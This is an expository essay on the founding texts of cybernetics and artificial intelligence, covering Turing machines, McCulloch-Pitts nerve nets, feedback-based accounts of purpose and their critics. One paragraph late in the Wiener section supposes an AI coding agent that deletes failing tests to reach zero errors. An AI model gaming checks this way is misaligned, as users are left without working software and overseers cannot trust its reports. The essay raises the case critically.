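# The founding texts of cybernetics and artificial intelligence and their philosophical commitments

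## What the founders inherited: computation, nerve nets and the study of behaviour

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Artificial intelligence is the attempt to build machines that perform tasks requiring intelligence when people do them. Both fields took shape in the 1940s and 1950s, mostly in the United States and Britain. Before their founders could build much, they had to decide what would count as thinking and what it means for something to have a goal.

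Most of the founding texts come from six people. Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, coined the word "cybernetics" in 1947 from the Greek for a steersman. He explained purpose by negative feedback, in which a system measures the gap between its present state and its goal and acts to reduce it. Alan Turing (1912–1954), a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, described an abstract computing machine in 1936. In 1950 he proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator who sees only typed answers tries to tell a machine from a person. John McCarthy (1927–2011), an American mathematician, used the name "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College and spent much of his career trying to express common sense in logic. Allen Newell (1927–1992), a researcher at the RAND Corporation and later at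 Carnegie Mellon University, wrote programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles, which he offered as models of human thought. Herbert Simon (1916–2001), Newell's collaborator for decades, had studied how organisations make decisions before he came to the subject, and later won the Nobel prize in economics. Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), who organised the Dartmouth workshop with McCarthy, analysed the limits of single-layer neural networks and later described the mind as a society of small mindless parts.

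The main texts, in order of date:

- 1936: Turing, *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*
- 1943: Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and Julian Bigelow, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*
- 1943: McCulloch and Pitts, *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*
- 1948: Wiener, *Cybernetics*
- 1950: Turing, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*
- 1955: McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, the Dartmouth proposal
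- 1959: McCarthy, *Programs with Common Sense*
- 1960: Wiener, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*
- 1969: Minsky and Seymour Papert, *Perceptrons*
- 1976: Newell and Simon, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*
- 1986: Minsky, *The Society of Mind*

### Claims argued, conjectured and assumed

A philosophical commitment is a claim about mind, knowledge, purpose or value that a research programme relies on, whether or not it argues for the claim. The founding texts contain many such claims, of three kinds. Argued claims come with reasons that a reader can check. Conjectures come with an admission that nobody has yet shown them to be true. The Dartmouth proposal, for example, uses the word "conjecture" for its claim that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Assumptions are the unsupported claims that an argument starts from. McCulloch and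 Pitts number theirs from one to five in their paper on nerve cells, but most authors leave theirs implicit.

How a claim can be criticised depends on whether it is argued, conjectured or assumed. A bad step in the reasoning damages an argued claim, and years of failed attempts count against a conjecture, but an assumption can last for decades because nobody thinks it needs defending. Claims also change status as others take them up, and a later writer may assume what an earlier one only conjectured.

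### Turing's machine of 1936

The German mathematician David Hilbert had posed the "decision problem" (*Entscheidungsproblem*), which was to find a general method for determining whether any given formula of a certain logical system is provable. Turing suspected that no such method exists, but to prove this he first needed an exact account of what a method is. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated with pencil and paper, and Turing began his account with what such a person does.

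Turing's machine has a paper tape marked off in squares. Each square is blank or holds one symbol from a finite set, and the machine scans one square at a time. It is always in one of a finite number of states. Its state and the scanned symbol determine what it does next. It can print or erase a symbol on that square, move one square left or right, and change state. Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, leaving a blank square after each digit. Its full table of instructions takes four lines in the simplified lettering of Copeland's *The Essential Turing* (2004).

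| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | blank | print 0, move right | b |
| b | blank | move right | c |
| c | blank | print 1, move right | d |
| d | blank | move right | a |

Every square this machine scans is blank, so only its state determines whether a 0 or a 1 comes next. The states serve as the machine's memory of its place in the sequence.

Turing then noticed that a table like this can itself be written as a string of symbols. He wrote the first state as DA, the second as DAA and so on, and a blank as D, a 0 as DC and a 1 as DCC. The first line of the table (in state a, on a blank, print 0, move right, go to state b) becomes DADDCRDAA. Joined with semicolons, the lines give a complete description of the machine, which can be written on a tape.

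The universal machine's tape holds such a description of some other machine, followed by a running record of that machine's tape, its state and the square it is scanning. The universal machine looks up the current state and symbol in the record, searches the description for the rule that begins with that pair, carries out the rule on the record, and starts again. These steps need only comparing, copying and erasing, and one fixed table of rules can cover all of them. Since every machine of this kind has a finite table, and every finite table has a description, one machine can imitate all the others. Giving it a new task changes only the description on the tape. Turing said in a 1947 lecture that the complexity of the imitated machine "is concentrated in the tape".

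Turing uses the same coding to prove that there are questions no method can answer. Suppose a machine D could read the description of any machine and decide whether that machine goes on printing digits for ever. Turing combines D with the universal machine to make a machine H, which works through all possible descriptions in turn. Whenever D answers yes, H runs the machine described to get the next digit of its own output, taking the first digit from the first such machine, the second digit from the second, and so on. Eventually H reaches its own description. If D answers yes, H must find a digit that it can find only by first finding that digit, so it stalls and D is wrong. If D answers no, H moves on and prints digits for ever, so D is wrong. D therefore cannot exist, and from this Turing goes on to show that Hilbert's problem has no solution.

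All of this depends on the claim that the machine captures everything a person can do by following a method. Turing argues for it from the limits of the person calculating. A person can take in only so many symbols at a glance, and so cannot immediately see whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. The stock of symbols must be finite, because an infinite stock would contain symbols too alike to tell apart, and Turing says the number of states of mind is finite for the same reason. He admits that such arguments are "appeals to intuition" and therefore "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". They are still good reasons to accept the claim about calculation, but showing that all thinking is calculation would take a further premise.

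The extent of this paper's influence on the later founders is open to dispute. Copeland traces the modern computer, which keeps its program in memory, directly to the universal machine. A historical article in *Communications of the ACM* is more cautious and remarks that Turing's fame has created demand for arguments that he must have invented the computer. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) reports that Newell and Simon said Turing had not inspired their work.

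### Nerve cells that carry out logic

Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a mathematician, asked in 1943 what a network of nerve cells could compute. They started from the physiological fact that a nerve cell either fires or does not. They treated each firing as a statement that is true or false, such as "cell 1 fired at time *t*", and then looked for the logical relations between these statements.

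Their simplified cell adds up the signals arriving on its excitatory connections and fires one time step later if the sum reaches a fixed threshold. Any signal on an inhibitory connection prevents it from firing. (In their proof, the sum must exceed the threshold. The arithmetic below follows the usual textbook version, in which reaching it is enough.) A cell might have two inputs, A and B, each counting 1 when it fires and 0 when it does not.

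| A | B | Sum | Fires at threshold 2 | Fires at threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | yes |

A cell with one excitatory connection from each of two inputs, A and B, computes "A and B" if its threshold is 2 and "A or B" if its threshold is 1. If B's connection is inhibitory and the threshold is 1, the cell computes "A and not B". McCulloch and Pitts knew of no real cell that a single synapse could set off, so a threshold of 1 is an idealisation. It is harmless, because a cell with two connections from each input computes "or" at a threshold of 2.

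Wiring such cells together produces more complicated logic. The paper's example is a cold object that feels warm if it touches the skin briefly but cold if it is held there. McCulloch and Pitts make the "cold" cell fire if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two time steps. The "heat" cell fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago and was silent two steps ago. A single pulse from the cold receptor therefore produces warmth and no cold. (The formula also gives a pulse of warmth after a long cold touch ends, which they do not mention.) They prove that any network without loops computes an expression of this general kind, and that every such expression has a network that computes it. Networks with a tape can compute exactly what Turing's machines can.

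McCulloch and Pitts went on to conclude that a Turing machine can compute whatever an organism can, and that in psychology of any school "the fundamental relations are those of two-valued logic". Their theorems hold for cells that obey five assumptions, including that firing is all-or-none and that the network's structure never changes. Learning seems to break the last of these. They reply that any network whose connections change has an equivalent with fixed connections and loops, where a circulating signal keeps a trace of what happened, but they say this equivalence does not explain how learning works. The proofs establish that a nerve net can carry out logic, but the claim that a brain thinks this way goes further and rests heavily on the assumptions.

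Abraham notes in *(Physio)logical Circuits* that historians and scientists often treat the paper as a landmark in cybernetics. The paper influenced work on both machines that reason with logical symbols and neural networks, which are systems of simple connected units whose connection strengths determine what they do.

### Analogue and digital

McCulloch and Pitts had modelled the digital side of the nerve cell. A digital machine works with separate symbols and passes from one definite state to the next. An analogue machine represents the quantity of interest by a continuous physical quantity, such as a voltage or the turn of a shaft. A slide rule is analogue because it multiplies numbers by adding lengths, and its accuracy is limited by how finely the eye can read the scale. A digital machine gains accuracy by using more digits, but then needs more steps. Turing's machine is digital by definition,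 and his point about symbols too alike to tell apart is an argument that careful human calculation is digital too.

In the 1940s neither analogue nor digital machines had become dominant. Murray (1948), in *Theory of Mathematical Machines*, discussed "continuous machines" alongside sequential digital ones and found closely similar stability problems in both. In 1947 the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built the Homeostat, an analogue computer whose four linked units searched for a stable pattern of currents whenever something disturbed them.

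The brain has both discrete and continuous features. Its impulses are all-or-none, but McCulloch and Pitts themselves attributed some changes in a cell's responsiveness to continuous shifts in its threshold, which depend on electrical and chemical conditions. Anyone who treats the brain as a digital machine assumes that the continuous features can be left out, or that discrete steps can imitate them closely enough.

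### From behaviourism to functionalism

American psychologists, meanwhile, had spent a generation trying to explain behaviour without referring to the mind. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, Watson (1913) argued that psychology should aim to predict and control behaviour and should drop words like "consciousness". He objected to introspection as a method. Psychologists who used it could not agree on how many colour sensations there are, and when someone failed to reproduce a result, they blamed the observer's training, whereas a physicist would have blamed the apparatus.

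The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* distinguishes three doctrines with this name. Methodological behaviourism holds that psychology should study behaviour, not inner states. Psychological behaviourism explains behaviour by stimuli and rewards. For example, a hungry rat that gets food for pressing a lever when a light is on will press it more often when the light comes on again. Analytical behaviourism is about the meaning of words, and holds that to say someone believes it will rain is to say how that person tends to act. Behaviourism was very popular from the 1920s until cognitive science began to mature around 1960.

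A behavioural criterion is more modest than behaviourism. It is a test of whether something thinks or has a purpose, based only on what it does. One can use such a test and still believe that a thing's inner workings are real and worth studying. This distinction matters particularly for the cyberneticians, who judged purpose by behaviour. Asaro explains in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that they defied the behaviourists by bringing purpose back into science.

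In the 1950s, critics of analytical behaviourism argued that a belief cannot be defined in terms of behaviour without mentioning other mental states. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. Defining the belief therefore brings in a desire, and defining the desire brings in further beliefs.

Functionalism defines a mental state by its role, meaning its causes, its effects and its relations to other mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example, in which pain is the state that injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the wish for the state to stop, and wincing. On this view, if one kind of nerve fibre plays that role in humans and a piece of silicon plays it in a Martian, both the humans and the Martian can be in pain.

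Turing's four-line table shows why computing machines made the idea attractive. State b in that table is just the state in which the machine, on a blank square, moves right and goes into state c. A machine can be in state b whether it is built from brass wheels or electronic valves, as long as it follows the table. In papers of 1960 and 1967, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that mental states are states of this kind, though he preferred machines whose rules give probabilities for the next state.

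Philosophers did not fully work out functionalism until the last third of the twentieth century, after most of the founding texts had appeared. When Watson wrote about "functional psychology" in 1913, he meant an older school that studied what conscious processes are for, and he called behaviourism "the only consistent and logical functionalism". Turing could not have called himself a functionalist in the later sense in 1950. Later readers found in his paper the idea that thoughts are states with a certain role, which goes some way beyond the test he proposed.

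## Wiener: purpose explained as feedback

Many scientists of the early 1940s distrusted teleology, the explanation of things by their purposes. Saying that a cat runs in order to catch a mouse seems to explain the running by an event that has not happened yet, and a cause cannot come after its effect. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) offered a way to keep purposes without backward causes. Arturo Rosenblueth was a Mexican physiologist at Harvard Medical School, and Julian Bigelow was an engineer working with Wiener on a wartime project. The paper called behaviour teleological when negative feedback controls it, so that the remaining gap between the current state and the goal drives the act at each moment. By this definition, a torpedo that steers by the sound of a ship is as purposeful as the cat.

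### The gun that had to aim ahead

Wiener and Bigelow were trying to build a device to predict the path of enemy aircraft. If a shell takes ten seconds to arrive, the gun must aim a kilometre ahead of a plane flying at 100 metres a second. The simplest forecast extends the plane's present course in a straight line. Wiener (1948) explains in *Cybernetics* that this has much to recommend it, because a pilot who turns spends longer under fire. Once the first shell has burst, however, the pilot will probably start to dodge.

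A pilot who dodged as unpredictably as a good poker player would be nearly impossible to hit. Wiener gave several reasons why pilots do not. Too sharp a turn makes the pilot faint and may break up the plane. The controls change only the plane's acceleration, which takes time to change its speed and longer to change its position. A pilot under fire is also likely to fall back on trained habits. The plane's curved path therefore has regularities, and a machine might use the path so far to forecast the rest.

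Wiener wanted to describe both the pilot and the gunners mathematically so that the machinery could allow for their behavior. He and Bigelow concluded that feedback was an extremely important part of voluntary action. Their model was a ship's steering engine. The wheel sets a position for the tiller. The steam valves are open whenever the tiller is away from that position, and the tiller closes them when it arrives. If friction holds the tiller back, the valves let in more steam, so it reaches the right position under a heavy or a light load.

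The predictor had little practical use because the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special apparatus for predicting curved paths, but the government used the mathematics to smooth data.

### What the 1943 paper counts as purpose

Rosenblueth and his co-authors begin by considering an object apart from its surroundings and studying only its inputs and outputs. An input is any outside event that changes the object, and an output is any change that the object makes in its surroundings. They leave the object's structure to a different kind of study, which they call "functional". (The word can mislead later readers, since functionalism ignores what a thing is made of.) They define behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. This covers nearly everything, so they narrow it down with a series of two-way splits.

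| Split | What decides it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Whether the object itself supplies the energy of its output | A thrown object and a soaring bird are passive |
| Purposeful or random | Whether an observer may interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal | A homing torpedo is purposeful; a roulette wheel and a clock are not |
| Feedback or non-feedback | Whether signals from the goal modify the act while it is going on | The torpedo uses feedback; a frog striking at a fly does not |
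| Predictive or non-predictive | Whether the object acts on where its goal will be | A cat chasing a mouse predicts; an amoeba following a source does not |
| Order of prediction | How many paths the object must foresee | One for the cat; two for a person throwing a stone at a moving target |

A goal, in their definition, is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. The torpedo's goal is contact with the ship. A clock was made for a purpose and moves in an orderly way, but its hands have no final position to reach. A gun can serve a marksman's purpose, but it can also be fired at random. A machine is therefore not purposeful just because its maker or user has a purpose. The goal has to play a part in how the machine works, as it does in the torpedo.

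The phrase "may be interpreted" is loose, and Rosenblueth and his co-authors concede that their definition is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless". They defend the concept of purpose by appeal to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses to drink, but does not choose which muscles to contract or in what order. They call the purpose of such an act a physiological fact. In their view, physiologists had failed to explain voluntary movement because stimulating the motor area of the brain activates the muscles without activating a purpose.

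The argument about voluntary action is the weakest point in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology." The paper announces a method that looks only at inputs and outputs, then bases the idea of purpose on what people are aware of when they act. Physiologists' failure to explain voluntary action also had many possible causes besides the one the paper suggests.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is also inconsistent about feedback. It states that "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", but then lists the frog's strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, since the strike ends before a nerve signal could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. The first statement probably means that some signal must come from the goal at some time (the frog has to see the fly before it jumps), while feedback behaviour needs signals during the act. The paper reserves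 the word "teleological" for feedback behaviour.

Prediction depends on the senses. A bloodhound follows a trail without predicting, because smell gives it only distance and direction, while sight lets a cat judge where a mouse will be. Prediction also depends on how the nervous system is organised. Rats and dogs probably cannot make predictions of the third or fourth order, and Rosenblueth and his co-authors suggest that this limit may explain part of the gap between humans and other mammals. If so, what looks like a difference in kind would be partly a difference in degree.

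They conclude that machines and organisms show the same broad classes of behaviour, and that no characteristic unique to either had appeared so far. The claim is cautious because it concerns only behaviour. Machines and organisms differ deeply in their internal workings. A human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working in parallel, while a television receiver of the time scanned a picture point by point, at about 20 million points a second. They remark that "the ultimate model of a cat is of course another cat", and they expect engineers to build robots out of metal and vacuum tubes for the time being, and perhaps out of proteins later.

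### The arithmetic of correction

In this example, a device starts 10 units from its goal and corrects a fraction *k* of its remaining error at each step. If the error is *e*, the device moves *ke* towards the goal, so each step multiplies the error by (1 − *k*). A negative error in the table means that the device has gone past the goal.

| Step | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
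| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | −5 | −15 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | −1.25 | −33.75 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 50.625 |

With *k* = 0.5 the device approaches its target from one side. With *k* = 1.5 it overshoots every time, but each overshoot is half the size of the last, so it still settles. With *k* = 2.5 it swings further and further away, although every correction is in the right direction. The error shrinks whenever *k* is between 0 and 2. At exactly 2 the device swings between 10 and −10 forever.

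Feedback also corrects for disturbances. If a gust pushes the first device 4 units off course, the next step reduces the error by 2 units and the step after that by 1 more. A device that had calculated its whole path in advance would still be 4 units off at the end.

Delay, which all real machines and bodies have, makes overshooting worse. Suppose the device starts at rest with an error of 10 and at each step corrects the error it had one step earlier. With *k* = 1.5, the errors run 10, −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5, 36.25, and the swings keep growing. Without the delay, the errors shrank toward zero at the same *k*.

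Wiener and Bigelow knew this wild swinging from machinery, where engineers call it hunting. They asked Rosenblueth whether any illness makes patients overshoot and oscillate uncontrollably when they reach for something. He answered at once that there was one, which doctors call purpose tremor. It often goes with injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. At rest such a patient shows no obvious problem. But if the patient carries a glass of water from a table to the mouth, the hand swings more widely the nearer the glass gets, and the water spills. The three suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement. Too little feedback is also disabling. Syphilis of the spinal cord can destroy the sense of where one's limbs are, and the patient then cannot pick up a pencil without watching the hand.

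Wiener counted purpose tremor as a significant confirmation of the theory. It deserves more weight than an analogy noticed afterwards, because he and Bigelow predicted the symptom from the theory before they learned that it existed. But the evidence is still a resemblance between two patterns of movement, and different mechanisms could produce similar patterns. Wiener drew from it a conclusion about "at least some voluntary activity".

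Prediction lets a device keep up with a moving target, as the same arithmetic shows. If the target moves 2 units further away at every step, a device with *k* = 0.5 never catches it and ends up trailing by 4, because at that distance each correction of 2 only makes up for the target's last move. If the device also adds the target's last movement to its correction, the lag disappears. The cat predicts its target's movement and the amoeba does not, but this prediction works only while the mouse runs straight.

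### What *Cybernetics* added

Feedback devices existed long before cybernetics. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, begins their history in the third century BC with Ktesibios of Alexandria, whose water clock had a vessel that kept its own water level constant so that the flow stayed steady. James Watt's governor of 1788 kept a steam engine at an even speed. In 1927 the engineer Harold Black used negative feedback to stabilise the amplifiers for undersea telephone cables. The 1943 paper extended the principle to purposeful behaviour in general, and Wiener's 1948 book combined it with a theory of messages.

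Wiener and Bigelow had found that the better their early predictors followed a smooth curve, the more a little roughness in the curve made them oscillate. The best design therefore depended on the statistics of the curves the machine would have to predict.

In the simplest case, the forecast uses only the present reading. Let *x* be a plane's present distance from its average course, *r* the correlation between one reading and the next, and *ax* the forecast of the next reading. The average squared error, as a share of the natural variation, is then 1 − 2*ar* + *a*², which is smallest when *a* equals *r*. If *r* is 0.8, the best forecast is 0.8*x*, and its error is 0.36. If the same rule is used for planes whose *r* is 0.3, the error rises to 1.16, which is worse than the error of 1 from always forecasting no deviation. Wiener solved the general problem, in which the forecast can use the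 whole past of the curve.

He treated a curve of this kind as a message, meaning any sequence of measurable events spread over time. A telephone call, the track of a plane and a hand's signal of its own position are all messages. Because a machine that corrects itself depends on messages about its error, he came to see control engineering and communication engineering as one subject. He measured the information in a message in units of a single decision between two equally probable alternatives, so picking out one of eight equally likely headings takes three decisions. If only one message is possible, sending it conveys no information. Wiener credits the statistician R. A. Fisher and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories with reaching the same idea at about the same time.

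Wiener used these tools to redescribe the nervous system. He argued that some of its most characteristic activities run in a circle, out through the muscles and back in through the sense organs. Earlier physiologists had treated it as a self-contained organ that receives signals from the senses and sends signals to the muscles. Wiener also drew on McCulloch and Pitts's model of nerve cells, comparing the cells' all-or-none firing to the choice of one binary digit in a computing machine.

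In the book, Wiener works out the mathematics of prediction, but his theory of the brain is mostly a plan. He says that he and Rosenblueth saw the 1943 paper as a programme for a large body of experiments. The same mathematics describes a gun and a hand, which is a good reason to look for similar mechanisms in both but does not guarantee that the search will succeed.

### A machine that changes its own settings

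The torpedo corrects its course by a fixed rule, and if the rule is bad, the torpedo keeps missing its target. Ross Ashby's Homeostat of 1947 could replace its rule. Asaro traces the idea to a paper Ashby published in 1940 on how living things keep vital quantities, such as body temperature, within limits. Ashby called these quantities essential variables. When one of the Homeostat's essential variables left its permitted range, the machine changed its other settings at random until the variable returned to that range.

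The device from the table shows the principle if it has a dial for *k* and spins the dial whenever its error passes 20. With *k* at 2.5, the error reaches 22.5 on the second step and the dial spins. If the dial runs from 0 to 4, the error shrinks at half its settings, so the device will usually find a workable one within a few spins, without needing to detect why the old setting failed. Asaro counts this kind of goal-directed search among the ideas that became central to artificial intelligence. But blind search becomes slow when a machine has many dials and only a few combinations work.

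### Richard Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor, then at Brown University, argues in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that the definitions are too broad. *Philosophy of Science* printed his paper, the reply and a rejoinder in its October 1950 issue. If behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, Taylor objects, a rock that lies still while other things move past it is behaving. Similarly, a torpedo that a ship pulls by a wire fixed to its nose ends up at the ship, and the wire corrects any drift on the way, yet nobody would call the torpedo purposeful. He also finds it unclear how to identify a machine's goal without bringing in somebody's human purposes, since any process that stops must stop somewhere.

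Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied with some irritation that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their paper. They asked readers to imagine a car following a man to run him down, and questioned what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person or a set of mechanical sensors and controls is driving. Rózsahegyi (1969), in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a Hungarian study of the cybernetic idea of an "inner goal", reports that they dismissed the designer's aims as irrelevant and gave each machine a goal of its own. The torpedo's goal is the source of the sound, and a mechanical dog's goal is the rabbit it chases. A light-sensitive machine may have the goal of reaching light or avoiding it.

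In his rejoinder Taylor admitted that he had never said what he took purpose to be. He now proposed that purposeful behaviour requires an agent that desires some outcome and believes that the behaviour will help bring it about. He also noted that the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had discussed a nearly identical thesis in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam governor as examples.

Taylor was right about the breadth of the definition, although the towed torpedo does not show it. The ship supplies the torpedo's energy, so the 1943 classification already counts the torpedo as passive. A cup of hot coffee is a better example. It is active because it supplies the heat it gives off, and it moves towards a definite final condition, the temperature of the room. Its rate of cooling depends on how far it is from that temperature, and if the difference halves every few minutes, it reproduces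 the first column of the table above (10, 5, 2.5). The coffee's cooling therefore counts as purposeful under the definition as written.

Unlike the coffee, the torpedo has a detector. If the detector were covered, the torpedo would run on at full speed and miss, because the detector's weak signal steers it but does not power it. The coffee has no separate signal to block. Rosenblueth and his co-authors could have included this separation of signal from power in their definition, but it concerns an object's internal organisation, which their method had set aside. A purely behavioural criterion of purpose therefore seems to need supplementing with the structural study that they called "functional".

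Rózsahegyi reports a further objection from the philosopher Israel Scheffler. On the feedback account, signals from the goal guide the behaviour, but a final state lies in the future and cannot send signals. The goal must therefore be an object that exists throughout, such as the ship a torpedo pursues. That works for torpedoes, but a cat can wait at the hole of a mouse that has died, and people have searched for cities that never existed.

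Storing the goal inside the system removes this problem. In a flush toilet, the position of the float sets the water level at which the valve closes, so no signal has to come from the future or a distant object. But then something inside the system represents the goal, which raises the question of who put it there. Rózsahegyi answers that the final state first exists as a goal in a person's mind, and that a machine's goals make sense only within the human activity the machine belongs to. She still grants that a homing torpedo differs in kind from a hunting rifle, because the appearance of the target changes how the torpedo's whole mechanism works.

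In the 1970s William Powers, a later theorist of feedback, argued that a natural control system controls its own inputs, and that the effects an outside observer notices may be by-products. An observer can therefore look for the system's goal by disturbing one quantity after another and seeing which of them the system restores.

Taylor's own account has a problem too. To cover people who act without reflection, he allowed beliefs that nobody has ever put into words. He says that a man whose chair collapses believed it would hold him, even if the man never thought about it. But the evidence for that belief is that the man sat down. If behaviour can be evidence of such a belief, Taylor needs a further reason to deny that the torpedo has one. He argued well that feedback is not sufficient for purpose, but his case that machines cannot have purposes is much weaker.

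### The enemy pilot

In *The Ontology of the Enemy* (1994), the historian Peter Galison argues that cybernetics turned wartime science's picture of the enemy into a peacetime theory of human nature. In that picture, the enemy was a calculating opponent so bound up with his machine that the line between man and aircraft hardly mattered. On Galison's account, Wiener modelled the enemy pilot in this way to help gunners shoot him down, then applied the model to the gunners themselves, and later to human beings in general.

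Wiener's own account supports part of Galison's reading. He describes a pilot with little freedom of action, limited by his aircraft and his training, and a gun-pointer who is an essential part of the fire-control system. The examples in the 1943 paper also fit. Apart from the glass of water, nearly all its purposeful acts are attempts to hit or catch something, by a torpedo, a snake, a frog, a cat, or a person with a stone, a sling or a bow. Purposes without a target, such as keeping a promise or bringing up a child, do not appear. Galison's reading helps explain this narrow range of examples. It does not show that the theory is false, since an idea from a gunnery project can turn out to be true of hands and eyes. It also gives less weight to Rosenblueth, who had a background in how the body regulates itself and knew of the patients with purpose tremor.

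In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering sees the founding move as generalising negative feedback, which engineers had long used, as far as it would go, until one analysis covered servomechanisms, animals and intentional human action. He says cyberneticians pictured a brain geared into the world through feedback loops, whereas in the 1950s researchers in symbolic AI, which builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules, pictured a brain that mainly thinks. His account fits the pencil and the glass of water well, since both explanations depend on a loop that runs outside the skull.

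### Whose goal it is

The dispute between Taylor and the cyberneticians continues in biology. In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) argues that cyberneticians had things backwards when they tried to understand living things on the model of artefacts. A knife has a purpose because somebody made it or uses it, whereas an organism grows, repairs itself and survives through its own activity. Nahas holds that a goal must belong to an agent, meaning a system that pursues a particular way of life, and that a feedback mechanism does not by itself show that there is an agent. This account contradicts the 1943 definition and implies that most machines have no goals of their own, though a machine that maintained itself would be a harder case.

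AI researchers have mostly kept the behavioural criterion for goals but dropped the requirement of feedback. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues ask how fully a model uses its capabilities towards a goal that a user gives it. They measured what each model could do on small subtasks, then compared its result on a larger task with what those capabilities should have made possible. Most of the models fell short, and prompts urging them to try harder helped only moderately. The method separates trying from succeeding, as the 1943 paper does when it describes the patient who spills the water as acting with a purpose. But the user states the goal in words, so the method does not test whether a model has goals of its own.

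David Abel and colleagues, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), return to the vagueness of "may be interpreted". They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and argue that it can be measured only relative to a frame of reference, which includes a choice of where the system ends and its surroundings begin. Rosenblueth and his co-authors drew such a boundary in passing when they began with an object "relatively abstracted from its surroundings". If Abel and colleagues are right, the vagueness is permanent, and a claim that an AI system has a goal is incomplete unless it specifies the frame.

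The choice of frame matters for an AI agent that repairs software. Such an agent can run a program's tests, read the failures, change the code and rerun the tests until none fail. The number of failing tests is its error, so its behaviour is teleological by the 1943 definition. If the agent deletes the failing tests, the error falls to zero and it reaches its goal within the loop, but the user still has no working program. In 1960 Wiener warned about machines whose makers had specified their purposes badly.

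## Turing: from "Can machines think?" to the imitation game

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow judged purpose by what an observer could see. Turing judged thinking in a similar way, but made the observer part of the experiment. He published his imitation game in 1950, two years after trying out its main ideas in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report to the National Physical Laboratory, where he had been designing a computer. The laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, dismissed the report as a schoolboy's essay. It did not appear in print until 1968, fourteen years after Turing's death.

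### Untaught machines and a game of chess

Turing suggested in 1948 that the cortex of a newborn child is an "unorganised machine", which training turns into something like a universal machine. He designed several machines of this kind. The simplest is a net of identical units wired together at random. Each unit takes signals from two others, and at every tick it goes to 0 if both signals were 1, and to 1 otherwise. This rule, "not both", is enough to build every operation of propositional logic. If both signals come from the same unit, it gives "not", and "not both" followed by "not" gives "and".

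In a second design, every connection has a switch that either carries the signal or blocks it, so a trainer can organise the net by setting the switches. Turing designed this machine to be changed, whereas McCulloch and Pitts had treated learning as a complication and replaced nets that change with equivalent fixed nets.

He also tried reward and punishment on a machine whose table of instructions is mostly blank. When the machine meets a situation the table does not cover, it picks an action at random, enters it provisionally in the table and carries it out. A "pain" signal erases all the provisional entries, and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent. Turing trained such a machine into a universal machine on paper. He found the method disappointing because, unlike someone teaching a child, he had to watch the machine for thousands of steps to work out which situations it could be in.

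The report also discusses the reasons people gave for denying that machines could be intelligent. Some were purely emotional, such as an unwillingness to admit that humanity could have rivals. Turing did not expect to argue anybody out of these, but he thought he could not wholly ignore them, because "the idea of 'intelligence' is itself emotional rather than mathematical". At the end he wrote that whether people regard a thing as intelligent depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing. One person may therefore see a good deal of intelligence in something while another, who has found out the rules of its behaviour, sees none.

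Turing proposed a small experiment to go with this remark. A poor chess player, C, exchanges moves by message with an opponent in another room, who is either another poor player or a person working out moves by following written rules (a "paper machine"). C may find it hard to tell which. Turing said he had done a version of this experiment.

The remark about emotion could be a claim about when people use the word "intelligent" or about what intelligence is. Turing did not choose between the two in 1948, and later readers have disagreed on the same point.

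### The question and its replacement

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, starts from the question "Can machines think?" and immediately replaces it with another. To answer the original question, he would have to define "machine" and "think". If he took the definitions from ordinary usage, the answer would come from something like a Gallup poll, which he calls absurd.

In the imitation game, a man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and exchanges typed messages with them. C has to say which is the woman. A tries to mislead C, and B tries to help. If C asks about hair length, for example, A can invent a hairstyle. Turing then has a machine take A's part and asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman.

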